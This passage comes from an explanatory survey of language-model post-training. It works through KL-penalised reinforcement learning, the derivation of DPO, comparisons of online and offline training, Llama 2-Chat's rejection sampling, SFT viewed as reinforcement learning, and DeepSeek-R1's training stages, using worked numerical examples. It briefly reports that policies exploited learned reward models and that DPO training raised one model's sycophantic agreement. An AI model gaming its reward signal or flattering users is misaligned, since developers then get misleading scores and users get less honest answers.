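| Answer | Reward | Reference model | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
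| B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 2 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

With β = 1, B is the most likely answer even though C has the higher reward, because the reference model made B three times as likely as C. Halving β squares each exponential factor, which makes C the most likely answer. The expected reward rises from 0.5 under the reference model to 1.06 with β = 1 and 1.59 with β = 0.5, while the divergence from the reference model grows from 0 to 0.30 and then 1.06.

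An answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward, since zero times any exponential is zero. Language models never give an answer a probability of exactly zero, but one in a billion is possible. With β = 0.5, such an answer would need a reward advantage of about 10.4 to offset a billionfold difference in probability. With InstructGPT's coefficient of 0.02, an advantage of 0.41 would be enough in theory. In practice, the answer would almost certainly never appear in the samples, so reinforcement learning could not reward it. The debate over whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities is partly about such rare answers.

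### Reward as evidence

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of new evidence and renormalises. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the formula as an actual Bayesian update, with the pretrained model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the best policy as the posterior.

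This interpretation is most natural when the reward is the logarithm of a probability. Suppose a model gives two continuations probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a classifier gives them a 25% and a 100% chance of being inoffensive. If the reward is the log of that chance and β = 1, multiplying each continuation's probability by its chance of being inoffensive gives 0.2 for both, so the best policy gives each a probability of 0.5. This is the model's original distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Setting β to 0.5 counts the classifier's evidence twice and changes the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.8.

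Korbak and colleagues use this view to explain why the KL penalty is needed. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer. Better exploration or a perfect reward would not prevent this, because the objective penalises any probability on the second-best answer. They also point to methods that fit a similar target distribution without reinforcement learning and work well, and conclude that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution rather than because it maximises reward. Their argument is strongest when reward maximisation runs to convergence, since Gao and colleagues found that stopping a run early can have the same effect as a penalty.

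In the doctoral thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) generalises the point by treating RLHF as a special case of distribution matching. One can also sample from the posterior without changing the model, by discarding unacceptable samples as they appear.

The Bayesian view describes only the optimum, which training may not reach. The network may be unable to produce the exact posterior with any weights, or the run may end too soon. With β = 0.02, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds between two answers by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, and a run of fixed length like InstructGPT's would normally stop well short of so extreme a policy. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain how reward grows with KL divergence during training and gives little help in choosing settings. Their account also takes the reward model as given, including any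 errors.

### From the formula to the DPO loss

To derive the DPO loss, start by taking the logarithm of the formula for π* and solving for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

In the example with β = 1, the probability of answer C rose from 0.1 to 0.343. The log of the ratio 0.343/0.1 is 1.23, and adding log Z, which is 0.77, gives C's reward of 2. A policy and its reference model therefore determine the reward of every answer, except for the term β log Z. This term is a serious obstacle because computing Z requires summing over every possible answer.

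The next step removes it. InstructGPT's reward model is an instance of the Bradley–Terry model, which puts the probability that a labeller prefers y_w to y_l at σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)). Both answers belong to the same prompt and so share the same Z, and β log Z cancels in the subtraction. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can compute:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

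Finally, put the model in training, π_θ, in place of the unknown π*, and adjust its weights to make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s_\theta(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

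This is InstructGPT's reward-model loss with s_θ, the implicit reward, in place of the score.

Suppose a labeller prefers C to A. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If training doubles C's probability to 0.2 and halves A's to 0.3, then with β = 1 the predicted preference for C is 80% and the loss is 0.22. With β = 0.1, the same change gives a prediction of only 53%. To reach 80%, the ratio of C's probability to A's would have to grow about a millionfold instead of fourfold. Spread evenly over a pair of 100-token answers, that is a change of about 7% in the probability of each token.

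Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the update depends on the probability that the policy's implicit reward assigns to the wrong choice. In the example, this probability is 0.5 at the start and 0.2 once the prediction reaches 80%. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can stay the same even when the preferred answer becomes less likely. If the preferred answer C falls from 0.1 to 0.05 and A falls from 0.6 to 0.075, the loss is again 0.22, and the freed probability goes to B, which was not in any comparison. The loss also does not always have a finite optimum. When a model can fit every pair in a finite dataset, the loss keeps falling as the gaps between log-ratios widen, so the learning rate and the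 number of passes also limit how far the policy moves.

### What remains of reinforcement learning

DPO keeps RLHF's objective, its reference model and its model of human preferences. It drops the separate reward model, the value network and the sampling of new answers. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes DPO as recasting alignment as supervised learning. The text comes from a fixed dataset, and the training signal is a comparison of two whole answers.

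Dropping the sampling changes how the KL penalty works. DPO compares the policy with the reference model only on the answers in its dataset, not on answers the policy generates. It therefore doesn't directly constrain what the policy does on other answers, as the rise of answer B shows.

The first results favoured DPO. Rafailov and colleagues used it to train a 6-billion-parameter model on Stiennon and colleagues' preference data for Reddit summaries. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred summaries alone did not significantly improve the model, so the rejected summaries were useful for training.

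In a smaller test, where models wrote positive film reviews, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. PPO therefore failed to reach the optimum of its own objective, and part of DPO's early advantage came from being easier to optimise.

### Why online training still did better

DPO and RLHF have the same objective and learn from the same comparisons. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that under ideal conditions they also lead to the same policy, however many comparisons there are, so there is no reason to use the more complicated RLHF. The proof assumes that the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards, that both stages of training reach their exact optimum, and, where there is a reference model, that the policy network can represent the best policy. Information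 theory also implies that a reward model can't hold more information about human preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and using it to label new samples adds no human judgments.

Their experiments nevertheless showed a clear gap between offline and online training. They used the Reddit summarization data and Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. For offline training, they ran DPO on the human comparisons. For online training, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT checkpoint, and used it to score 25 summaries per prompt drawn from the policy. They then ran DPO with the same settings on pairs made up of the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries for each prompt. Only the training pairs differed, yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the online policy's summaries. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained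 with offline DPO, without further human data.

Swamy and colleagues' method was "online" only in a limited sense, because they sampled answers once from the starting policy rather than throughout training. That makes the gap more striking, since a single batch of the model's own answers was enough to produce it.

They tested several explanations and found each insufficient:

- Extra samples might make the optimisation easier, but nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely changed the result.
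- Online training might regularise better towards the reference model, but both methods used the same regulariser.
- Reward models might benefit more from varied data, but online training still improved the DPO policy when all the comparisons came from a single model.
- Reward models might generalise better to unfamiliar answers. They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, which itself needs explaining.

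### Is judging easier to learn than generating?

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model reads the finished text, while a policy has to choose each word before the rest exists, so its probabilities must already reflect how good the likely continuations are. A simple rule for judging may therefore correspond to a very complicated rule for writing. On this account, a network can learn the simple rule from a limited number of comparisons, and reinforcement learning then needs to search only among policies that are best for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches among all policies with the same amount of data.

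Swamy and colleagues checked four consequences of this idea.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Change the size of the reward model | A much smaller one chose among samples about as well as one of the policy's size; a larger one brought no clear gain |
| Make writing easier: two-word summaries | Online training added about 1 percentage point at most |
| Make judging harder: reward word overlap with a hidden reference summary | Online training added nothing |
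| Reduce the number of comparisons | The gap stayed at roughly 10–12 points |

The second and third tests are the most informative, because under the hypothesis the gap should vanish there, and it nearly did. But each result also has a more ordinary explanation. Two-word summaries leave little room for one policy to outdo another. A reward model without access to the reference summary may rank candidates badly, and training on bad rankings would fail under almost any theory. The fourth test fits the hypothesis but does not confirm it. The gap should close with unlimited data, but the experiments showed no sign of this with the data available.

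Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, challenge one version of the argument, which holds that DPO's implicit reward is less accurate because a model must learn to generate good answers to recognise them. They prove that an implicit reward can separate correct from incorrect answers by a margin δ while the total probability of correct answers grows by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.5 that factor is about 7, so a model that starts with one success in a billion attempts could distinguish correct from incorrect answers perfectly and still almost never generate a correct one.

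They also tried it on a standard hard problem, finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with the DPO-style loss could not produce any valid routes, although it distinguished valid routes from invalid ones in 99.3% of unseen cases, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model.

Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness of implicit rewards to their dependence on exact wording. An implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of particular tokens, so raising it for one answer can leave the reward for a paraphrase unchanged or lower it. An ordinary reward model scores the network's internal representation of the text, which paraphrases tend to share. In tests with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, ordinary reward models handled paraphrased and translated answers better. When the subject changed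 to mathematics or code, implicit rewards did as well or better.

These findings rule out the simplest version of the explanation, but not Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis about how much data a network needs to learn each kind of rule. Both groups found that a separate reward model usually learns more from the same preference pairs, but they disagree about why.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out what happens when the networks are too limited for the ideal conditions to hold. With unlimited data, the outcome depends on which network falls short:

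| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the best policy** | RLHF and DPO are equal | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | either may win |

Their small experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 were consistent with this. RLHF outperformed DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers, but DPO did better when they froze most of the reward model instead.

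Shi and colleagues find that a separate reward model can learn more accurately than DPO from limited data when only a few features of an answer matter. Their proof covers only a constructed task with two-token answers, where k of d features affect the reward. After n comparisons, the reward model's error can shrink in proportion to (k log d)/n, against d/n for DPO. With 50 relevant features out of 1,000, and ignoring constants, the reward model's error would be about a third of DPO's. The faster rate requires an estimator that is hard to compute. In their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 real comparisons, the separate reward model also did better, and its advantage grew as the data shrank.

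How DPO compares with reinforcement learning may also depend on model size. *Aletheia* (2026) compares ways of training models to judge computer code, including GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that replaces the value network with a comparison among several sampled answers. The paper reports that GRPO's lead over offline DPO fell from 23.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 6.7 points at 14 billion. At the larger size, DPO matched a partly online version of GRPO on the same measure at less than a quarter of the cost.

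### DPO in recent training recipes

Developers have mostly combined the two approaches. *WildTrace* (2026) lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three main parts of current post-training recipes. The preference pairs often come from models rather than people.

While developing Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues found that further SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B, a stronger model, made their reasoning model worse. They then paired the same texts with much poorer ones from Qwen3 0.6B and ran DPO on the pairs, which improved the model. The contrast in quality made the stronger model's texts useful for training even though imitating them no longer helped. Since DPO needs no samples from the model being trained, both answers in a pair can come from other models.

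Training on such pairs can have unintended effects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled at the DPO stage and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. Training only on the strong-against-weak pairs produced more sycophantic agreement than training only on pairs judged by a GPT model.

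DPO can also fail for technical reasons. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* found that DPO on Olmo 3's preference data at first left the model less accurate than it had been after SFT. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and a balancing mechanism spreads the work among them. The team had set that mechanism for the much higher learning rates of earlier stages. After they switched it off, DPO improved the quality of answers without harming reasoning.

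DPO comes at different points in different training recipes. *Thomson* (2026) describes a recipe with two DPO stages and no separate SFT stage before reinforcement learning. The developers left out the SFT stage because SFT quickly eroded the model's general abilities, while DPO eroded them much less. They added an SFT term to the loss where a task needed a particular format. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, describes offline DPO on 245,898 pairs as well as online DPO. The online stage came after reinforcement learning for the 8-billion-parameter model and after offline DPO for the 70-billion-parameter model.

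Some developers still prefer the full reinforcement learning loop. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses GRPO with an openly available reward model for open-ended questions, chosen over DPO so that the reward would act on the policy's own answers rather than a fixed dataset. Experiments by Swamy and colleagues support that choice, although the researchers attribute the benefit mainly to having a reward model that is easy to learn, with fresh samples as the means of using it.

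## Llama 2-Chat: a reward model that selects data for supervised training

A reward model can also improve a policy without a reinforcement learning loop. Developers sample several answers to each prompt, keep the one with the highest reward-model score, and train on it with ordinary SFT. Meta trained Llama 2-Chat (2023) largely this way, adding PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used for InstructGPT, only in the last of five rounds. Under simple conditions, SFT on selected answers and reinforcement learning produce the same first update, and several researchers have therefore argued that SFT is a form of reinforcement learning.

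### Five rounds of sampling and selection

Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) describes chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The team began supervised fine-tuning with public instruction data, but got better results after setting aside millions of those examples and using fewer, better ones written for the project. It stopped after collecting 27,540 of these. In a check of 180 examples, answers sampled from the fine-tuned model were often competitive with the human-written ones, so the team moved its annotation effort from writing answers to comparing them.

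Annotators made 1,418,091 comparisons. In each, they chose between answers from two versions of the model and recorded how much better the preferred answer was. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. On held-out helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model scored the annotators' preferred answer higher 63.2% of the time. The figure was 80.7% when annotators had called one answer significantly better and 54.7% when they saw almost no difference.

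The team collected comparisons in weekly batches. Before each new round, it gathered comparisons of the latest models' answers to keep the reward models up to date.

In each round of what Meta calls rejection sampling, the 70-billion-parameter model wrote K answers to each prompt, the best available reward model scored them, and the team fine-tuned on the top-scoring answer. This method adds a training step to best-of-n sampling, so that the model learns to produce in one attempt the kind of answer that previously took many.

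Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 10% of attempts and the reward model always scores correct answers above incorrect ones. The best of ten samples is correct 65% of the time. If fine-tuning raised the accuracy of single answers to 65%, the best of ten in the next round would almost always be correct. Real gains are much smaller, because reward models make mistakes and fine-tuning reproduces the selected answers imperfectly.

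Only the largest model went through this sampling. The smaller models trained on the largest model's selected answers, a form of distillation from a stronger model. The third version got worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems, after training only on samples from the second version. Adding the best samples from all earlier rounds fixed the problem.

For the fifth version, the team ran PPO on the model that rejection sampling had produced. *Llama 2* compares the two methods by breadth and depth. Rejection sampling has more breadth because it tries many answers to each prompt, while PPO tries one. PPO has more depth because each batch of answers comes from the newly updated model, while rejection sampling draws all its answers from the model as it was at the start of the round. Repeating the rounds narrows the difference between the methods.

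### Results and later use

Meta's own reward models scored Llama 2-Chat above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety from the third version onwards. These scores could be biased towards Llama 2-Chat, because its training had selected answers that scored highly on the same kind of model. With GPT-4 as judge, the margin was smaller, but the final version still won more than 60% of comparisons. Human raters saw less difference. On about 4,000 prompts, which included no coding or reasoning tasks, the 70-billion-parameter model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost the rest.

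Over-optimisation is still a risk when SFT replaces the reinforcement learning step, and Gao and colleagues also found it with best-of-n sampling. Meta checked for it with a second reward model trained on public preference data and saw no sign that the two models' scores were diverging. Meta suggests that the repeated rounds may have helped.

Meta kept the method for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the team typically sampled between 10 and 30 answers per prompt and used the best as SFT data. *CUA-Master* (2026) describes a similar process for training agents that operate a computer. Each round of SFT restarts from the same base checkpoint, with a larger dataset of action sequences that passed a check. Reinforcement learning comes last, to improve the agent after SFT stops bringing gains.

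### The two gradients

The expected reward for a prompt is the sum of π(y)r(y) over all answers. Its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises it fastest, is the sum of r(y)∇π(y). Since ∇π(y) equals π(y)∇log π(y), the sum is an average over the policy's own answers. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, set this gradient beside the one for SFT, and the pair has the same form as AlphaGo's two updates:

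$$\text{RL: } \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] \qquad\qquad \text{SFT: } \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

Here 𝒟 is the dataset of example answers, and the sign of the SFT loss is reversed so that both gradients point towards improvement.

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem and only the third and seventh are correct, with log-probability gradients g₃ and g₇. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reinforcement learning estimate of the gradient is (g₃ + g₇)/8, because the other six terms are zero. SFT on the two correct answers gives (g₃ + g₇)/2, which has the same direction. A learning rate four times as high would make the reinforcement learning step equally long.

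The match depends on using the 0-or-1 reward directly. PPO and GRPO instead subtract a baseline from it, such as the average reward, which is 0.25 in this example. The correct answers then get weights of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, so all eight affect the update. A fixed baseline makes individual updates less noisy without changing the average update over many batches.

Llama 2-Chat's selection rule also only approximates a 0-or-1 reward. It kept the best answer to every prompt, even if that answer was mediocre, so each prompt contributed one example. With a 0-or-1 reward, a prompt with six correct answers contributes three times as many examples as a prompt with two, and a prompt with none contributes nothing.

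### After the first update

The first update changes the model, so the eight answers are no longer a representative sample of its output. Reinforcement learning can draw new ones. Estimating the gradient from the old ones requires multiplying each term by an importance weight, which is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. If training has tripled the probability of the third answer and halved that of the seventh, their weights should be 3 and 0.5. SFT continues to weight them equally, which pulls the model towards producing each half the time, whereas the reinforcement learning objective does not depend on how the probability is divided between two correct answers.

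Importance weights are hard to use with long texts. As in the InstructGPT example, small changes in each token's probability multiply into a huge ratio for the whole answer, so a single answer can dominate the batch.

Even unfiltered samples go out of date as the model trains. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own answers, its ability to follow instructions fell at every usable learning rate. In theory, this training should change nothing on average, because the model already matches the distribution it is learning. The decline may occur because each finite batch differs slightly from that distribution. Training on the batch shifts the model, and the rest of the dataset then comes from what is effectively a different model.

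### What wrong answers add

Training only on the correct answers also wastes information. In the example, three-quarters of the model's sampling produced answers that SFT discards, and the share is larger on harder problems. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that because SFT has no wrong answers to push the model away from, it keeps the model closer to the one that produced the data, so the model can improve less before it needs new samples.

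However, simply giving old wrong answers a reward of −1 can ruin the model, because the objective has no maximum and training keeps lowering their probability. Lowering an answer's probability from 1% to 0.01% improves the objective by 4.6, and lowering it another hundredfold improves it by 4.6 again. Fresh samples rarely cause this problem, because an answer that has become very unlikely almost never appears in a batch.

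Le Roux and colleagues therefore apply the SFT update to correct answers and a negative update to wrong ones. They multiply the negative update by the answer's importance weight, capped at 1, so it shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. A wrong answer whose probability has fallen from 10% to 1% has a tenth of its original weight. In their tests on mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, training on old data with this method kept improving the model after PPO had stalled and the naive negative update had damaged the model.

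### SFT as a lower bound on expected reward

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, connect the two methods beyond the first update. Let u(y) be the importance weight π(y)/π_old(y), where π_old is the model or person that produced the original, unfiltered data. The expected reward of the current policy is the average of u(y)r(y) over that data. For any positive number, u is at least 1 + log u, so if rewards are never negative,

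$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[u(y)\,r(y)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[r(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] + \text{constant}$$

When the reward is 0 or 1, the expression on the right includes only the answers that passed the filter, so maximising it is the same as SFT on those answers. Raising the SFT objective therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The reward here is whatever the filter selects for, which may not be what the developers wanted.

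The guarantee weakens as training proceeds. The two sides of the inequality are equal at u = 1, but the bound is only 3.3 at u = 10. As u approaches zero, the bound falls towards minus infinity while the true value stays positive.

In their two-lever example, the left lever pays out half the time, the right lever always pays out, and the original data come from someone who chose between them at random. Right pulls are therefore twice as common as left pulls among the successes. SFT on the successful pulls produces a policy that picks right two-thirds of the time and earns 5/6 on average, which is better than the original 3/4 but below the maximum of 1. The policy still picks left sometimes because the dataset contains successful left pulls, and assigning them zero probability would make the loss infinite.

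Repeated rounds like those of Llama 2-Chat would raise the average reward further, from 5/6 to 0.90 and then 0.94, because each round of sampling, filtering and fully fitting the filtered samples doubles the odds of right over left. A round multiplies the probability of each action by its chance of success and renormalises. This is the Bayesian update from the discussion of KL penalties, with the logarithm of the success chance as the reward and β = 1. Under these ideal conditions, n rounds give the same result as a single optimisation with β = 1/n.

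Qin and Springenberg propose iw-SFT, a method to improve the model further without new samples. It weights each selected example by its importance weight, estimated using a recent copy of the model. In the lever example, right pulls gain weight as the policy favours them more, until the policy always pulls right. The same mechanism can make a language model collapse onto a few answers, so the method limits the weights.

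They tested it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 1,000 selected examples of worked reasoning.

| Test | SFT | iw-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 56.7% | 66.7% |
| MATH 500 | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 60.6% | 64.1% |

The AIME test has 30 problems, so the largest gain is three problems. Another model had written the reasoning, and its probabilities were not available, so the researchers used the starting model's probabilities. The weights were therefore rough approximations, and the proof does not strictly cover them.

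### A single formula for many methods

Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, write the gradients of SFT and several reinforcement learning methods in one form:

$$\text{gradient} = \mathbb{1}_{\text{stable}}\cdot\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\cdot\hat{A}\cdot\nabla\pi_\theta$$

- **∇π_θ** is the direction that makes the text more likely. It is the same in every method.
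- **Â**, the advantage, determines how strongly to move in that direction, or away from it if the value is negative. In SFT it is always 1. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation, so in the eight-answer example correct answers get 1.73 and wrong ones −0.58.
- **1/π_ref** gives more weight to unlikely text. Despite the notation, π_ref is not the reference model of the KL penalty. It is the current policy in SFT, and the policy that wrote the batch in PPO and GRPO. Some methods for outside data set it to 1 because they don't know the writer's probabilities.
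- **𝟙_stable** is 1 or 0. It switches off an update that would move the policy too far, as PPO's clipping does. SFT has no such switch.

With the SFT choices, the formula becomes ∇π_θ/π_θ, which is ∇log π_θ, the ordinary SFT gradient.

Lv and colleagues derive the formula from an objective that adds expected reward to a term for staying close to demonstrations. The objective's gradient is the reinforcement learning gradient plus a multiple of the SFT gradient. InstructGPT's objective already had this form, with pretraining text in place of demonstrations. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of training can share one loss "without intrinsic conflict". But any two terms can be added into one loss, and an update that raises the reward may still make the demonstrations less likely. The formula also doesn't determine which choice of terms works best. Each choice trades systematic error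 against noise, and the researchers acknowledge that the usual choices for outside data lack a full theoretical justification because a dataset covers so few of the possible answers.

The formula does make it easy to build methods that combine the two kinds of training. The researchers' own method measures how often the model solves a problem, then uses demonstrations if the model does badly and reinforcement learning if it does better. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 7 points higher with this method than with the strongest alternative they tested.

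### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, a teacher model scores each token that the student writes. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reward for a token as the log of the teacher's probability minus the log of the student's. If the student gives its chosen token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is −2.3. If the student's probability is 0.4 and the teacher's is 0.8, the reward is +0.69. Maximising this reward minimises the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher.

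One can describe the same method as supervised learning. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a version that uses only the sampled token from one that compares the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position. The whole-vocabulary version treats the teacher's distribution as a target, and the sampled-token version is a noisier estimate of the same quantity. Comparing only a subset of tokens is a compromise that takes less compute than comparing the whole vocabulary.

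The teacher's signal can show where an error occurred in a student's answer, which a score for the final answer cannot. Thinking Machines gave a small Qwen3 model, the student, a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated the puzzle as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. When a larger model, the teacher, scored the student's answer, it gave low probability to the words that started the mistaken reasoning. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the preceding text.

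In a direct comparison, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the resulting model to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The student matched its teacher in under 10 steps, and the researchers estimate that its training took 50 to 100 times less compute in total. They infer that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy, and that teaching a known strategy to another model takes much less. The estimate excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

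On-policy distillation can fail even with a higher-scoring teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the student and teacher must reason in compatible ways, and that the teacher must have abilities beyond what the student has already seen in training.

### Is SFT a form of reinforcement learning?

The mathematics supports this claim for selected data. When the reward is 0 or 1 and the answers come from the current model, the first SFT update has the same direction as a policy-gradient update. With answers from a fixed source, SFT maximises a lower bound on expected reward and can stop well short of the best policy.

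Some researchers extend the claim to all SFT. Jiang and colleagues describe how to rewrite the SFT gradient as an average over the model's own answers, where an exact copy of the demonstration earns a reward of 1 divided by its probability and every other answer earns zero. If the model would write the demonstration once in a thousand attempts, the reward is 1,000, so the size of the reward offsets its rarity. The identity is correct, but the reward changes with every update to the model, so SFT is not maximising a fixed reward. No one could train in practice by sampling answers and rewarding exact copies, because a model almost never reproduces a long demonstration word for word.

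The rewriting has still suggested changes to SFT. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) attributes SFT's weaker performance on unfamiliar problems to the large implied rewards for unlikely text, and multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability to offset them. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that this weighting helps in some kinds of reasoning but makes training unstable on other tasks.

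Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, instead connect SFT to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from expert behaviour. They prove that SFT implicitly learns a token-level reward that would explain the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning with this recovered reward then improved the SFT models on instruction-following tests, which suggests that SFT alone does not do everything reinforcement learning does.

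The largest practical difference is that a demonstration can introduce an answer the model would never have sampled, whereas reinforcement learning can train the model to outperform its data, learn from wrong answers and correct mistakes in its own text. Rejection sampling has some of the advantages of reinforcement learning because it uses a reward model to select from the model's own answers. The online DPO experiments also suggest that part of the benefit credited to reinforcement learning does not need a reinforcement learning update.

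In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose classifying methods first by where the text comes from and then by the kind of feedback, but the boundary between on-policy and off-policy text is a matter of degree. They count text from earlier versions of a model as off-policy, which would include most of Llama 2-Chat's rejection sampling, although Meta calls that a reinforcement learning algorithm. Llama 2-Chat's PPO stage also used slightly old text. It split each batch of 512 answers into groups of 64 and updated the model after each group, so the eighth update used answers the model had written seven updates earlier.

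## DeepSeek-R1: alternating reinforcement learning and supervised stages

Llama 2-Chat used learned reward models both to select answers for SFT and to score answers in PPO, so both steps risked over-optimisation. In mathematics and programming, a fixed check can often replace the learned model. A program compares the final answer with the correct one, or runs the code against a set of tests. Researchers call this score a verifiable reward.

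DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, used verifiable rewards to train two models that write out long reasoning before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes both. The company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with RL directly after pretraining. It trained DeepSeek-R1 by alternating SFT with RL, and used learned reward models only near the end.

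### R1-Zero: no supervised fine-tuning

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of which are active for each token. The team used a short template to instruct the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward had two parts with equal weight, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags. Neither part scored the reasoning itself. The team left out mathematical proofs because a program can't easily check them.

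Guo and colleagues skipped SFT because they suspected that human-written solutions would limit what the model tried. Such solutions often omit the checking and backtracking that went into them. The team also avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit them in long training runs.

At each of 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, compared with an average of 37.8% for human competitors. Taking the most common of many answers to each problem raised the model's score to 86.7%.

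The answers also grew much longer, and the model began to re-examine its own steps. According to the paper's supplement, words such as "mistake", "however" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early on, and its use rose sharply after step 8,000. The reward may not explain all of this late change, because at about step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped then.

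R1-Zero had faults as a product. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of reasoning, its text was hard to read, and it had no training in writing or open-ended conversation.

### The four stages of R1

R1 started from the same base model as R1-Zero. The table gives R1's scores after each training stage, with R1-Zero's for comparison. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, AlpacaEval uses a GPT-4 model to judge open-ended answers, and Aider-Polyglot tests code editing.

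| Model | Latest stage | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Aider-Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL on the base model | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 | 12.2 |
| R1 Dev1 | SFT on thousands of examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 6.7 |
| R1 Dev2 | RL with verifiable rewards | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 25.6 |
| R1 Dev3 | SFT on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 44.8 |
| R1 | RL with verifiable and learned rewards | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 53.3 |

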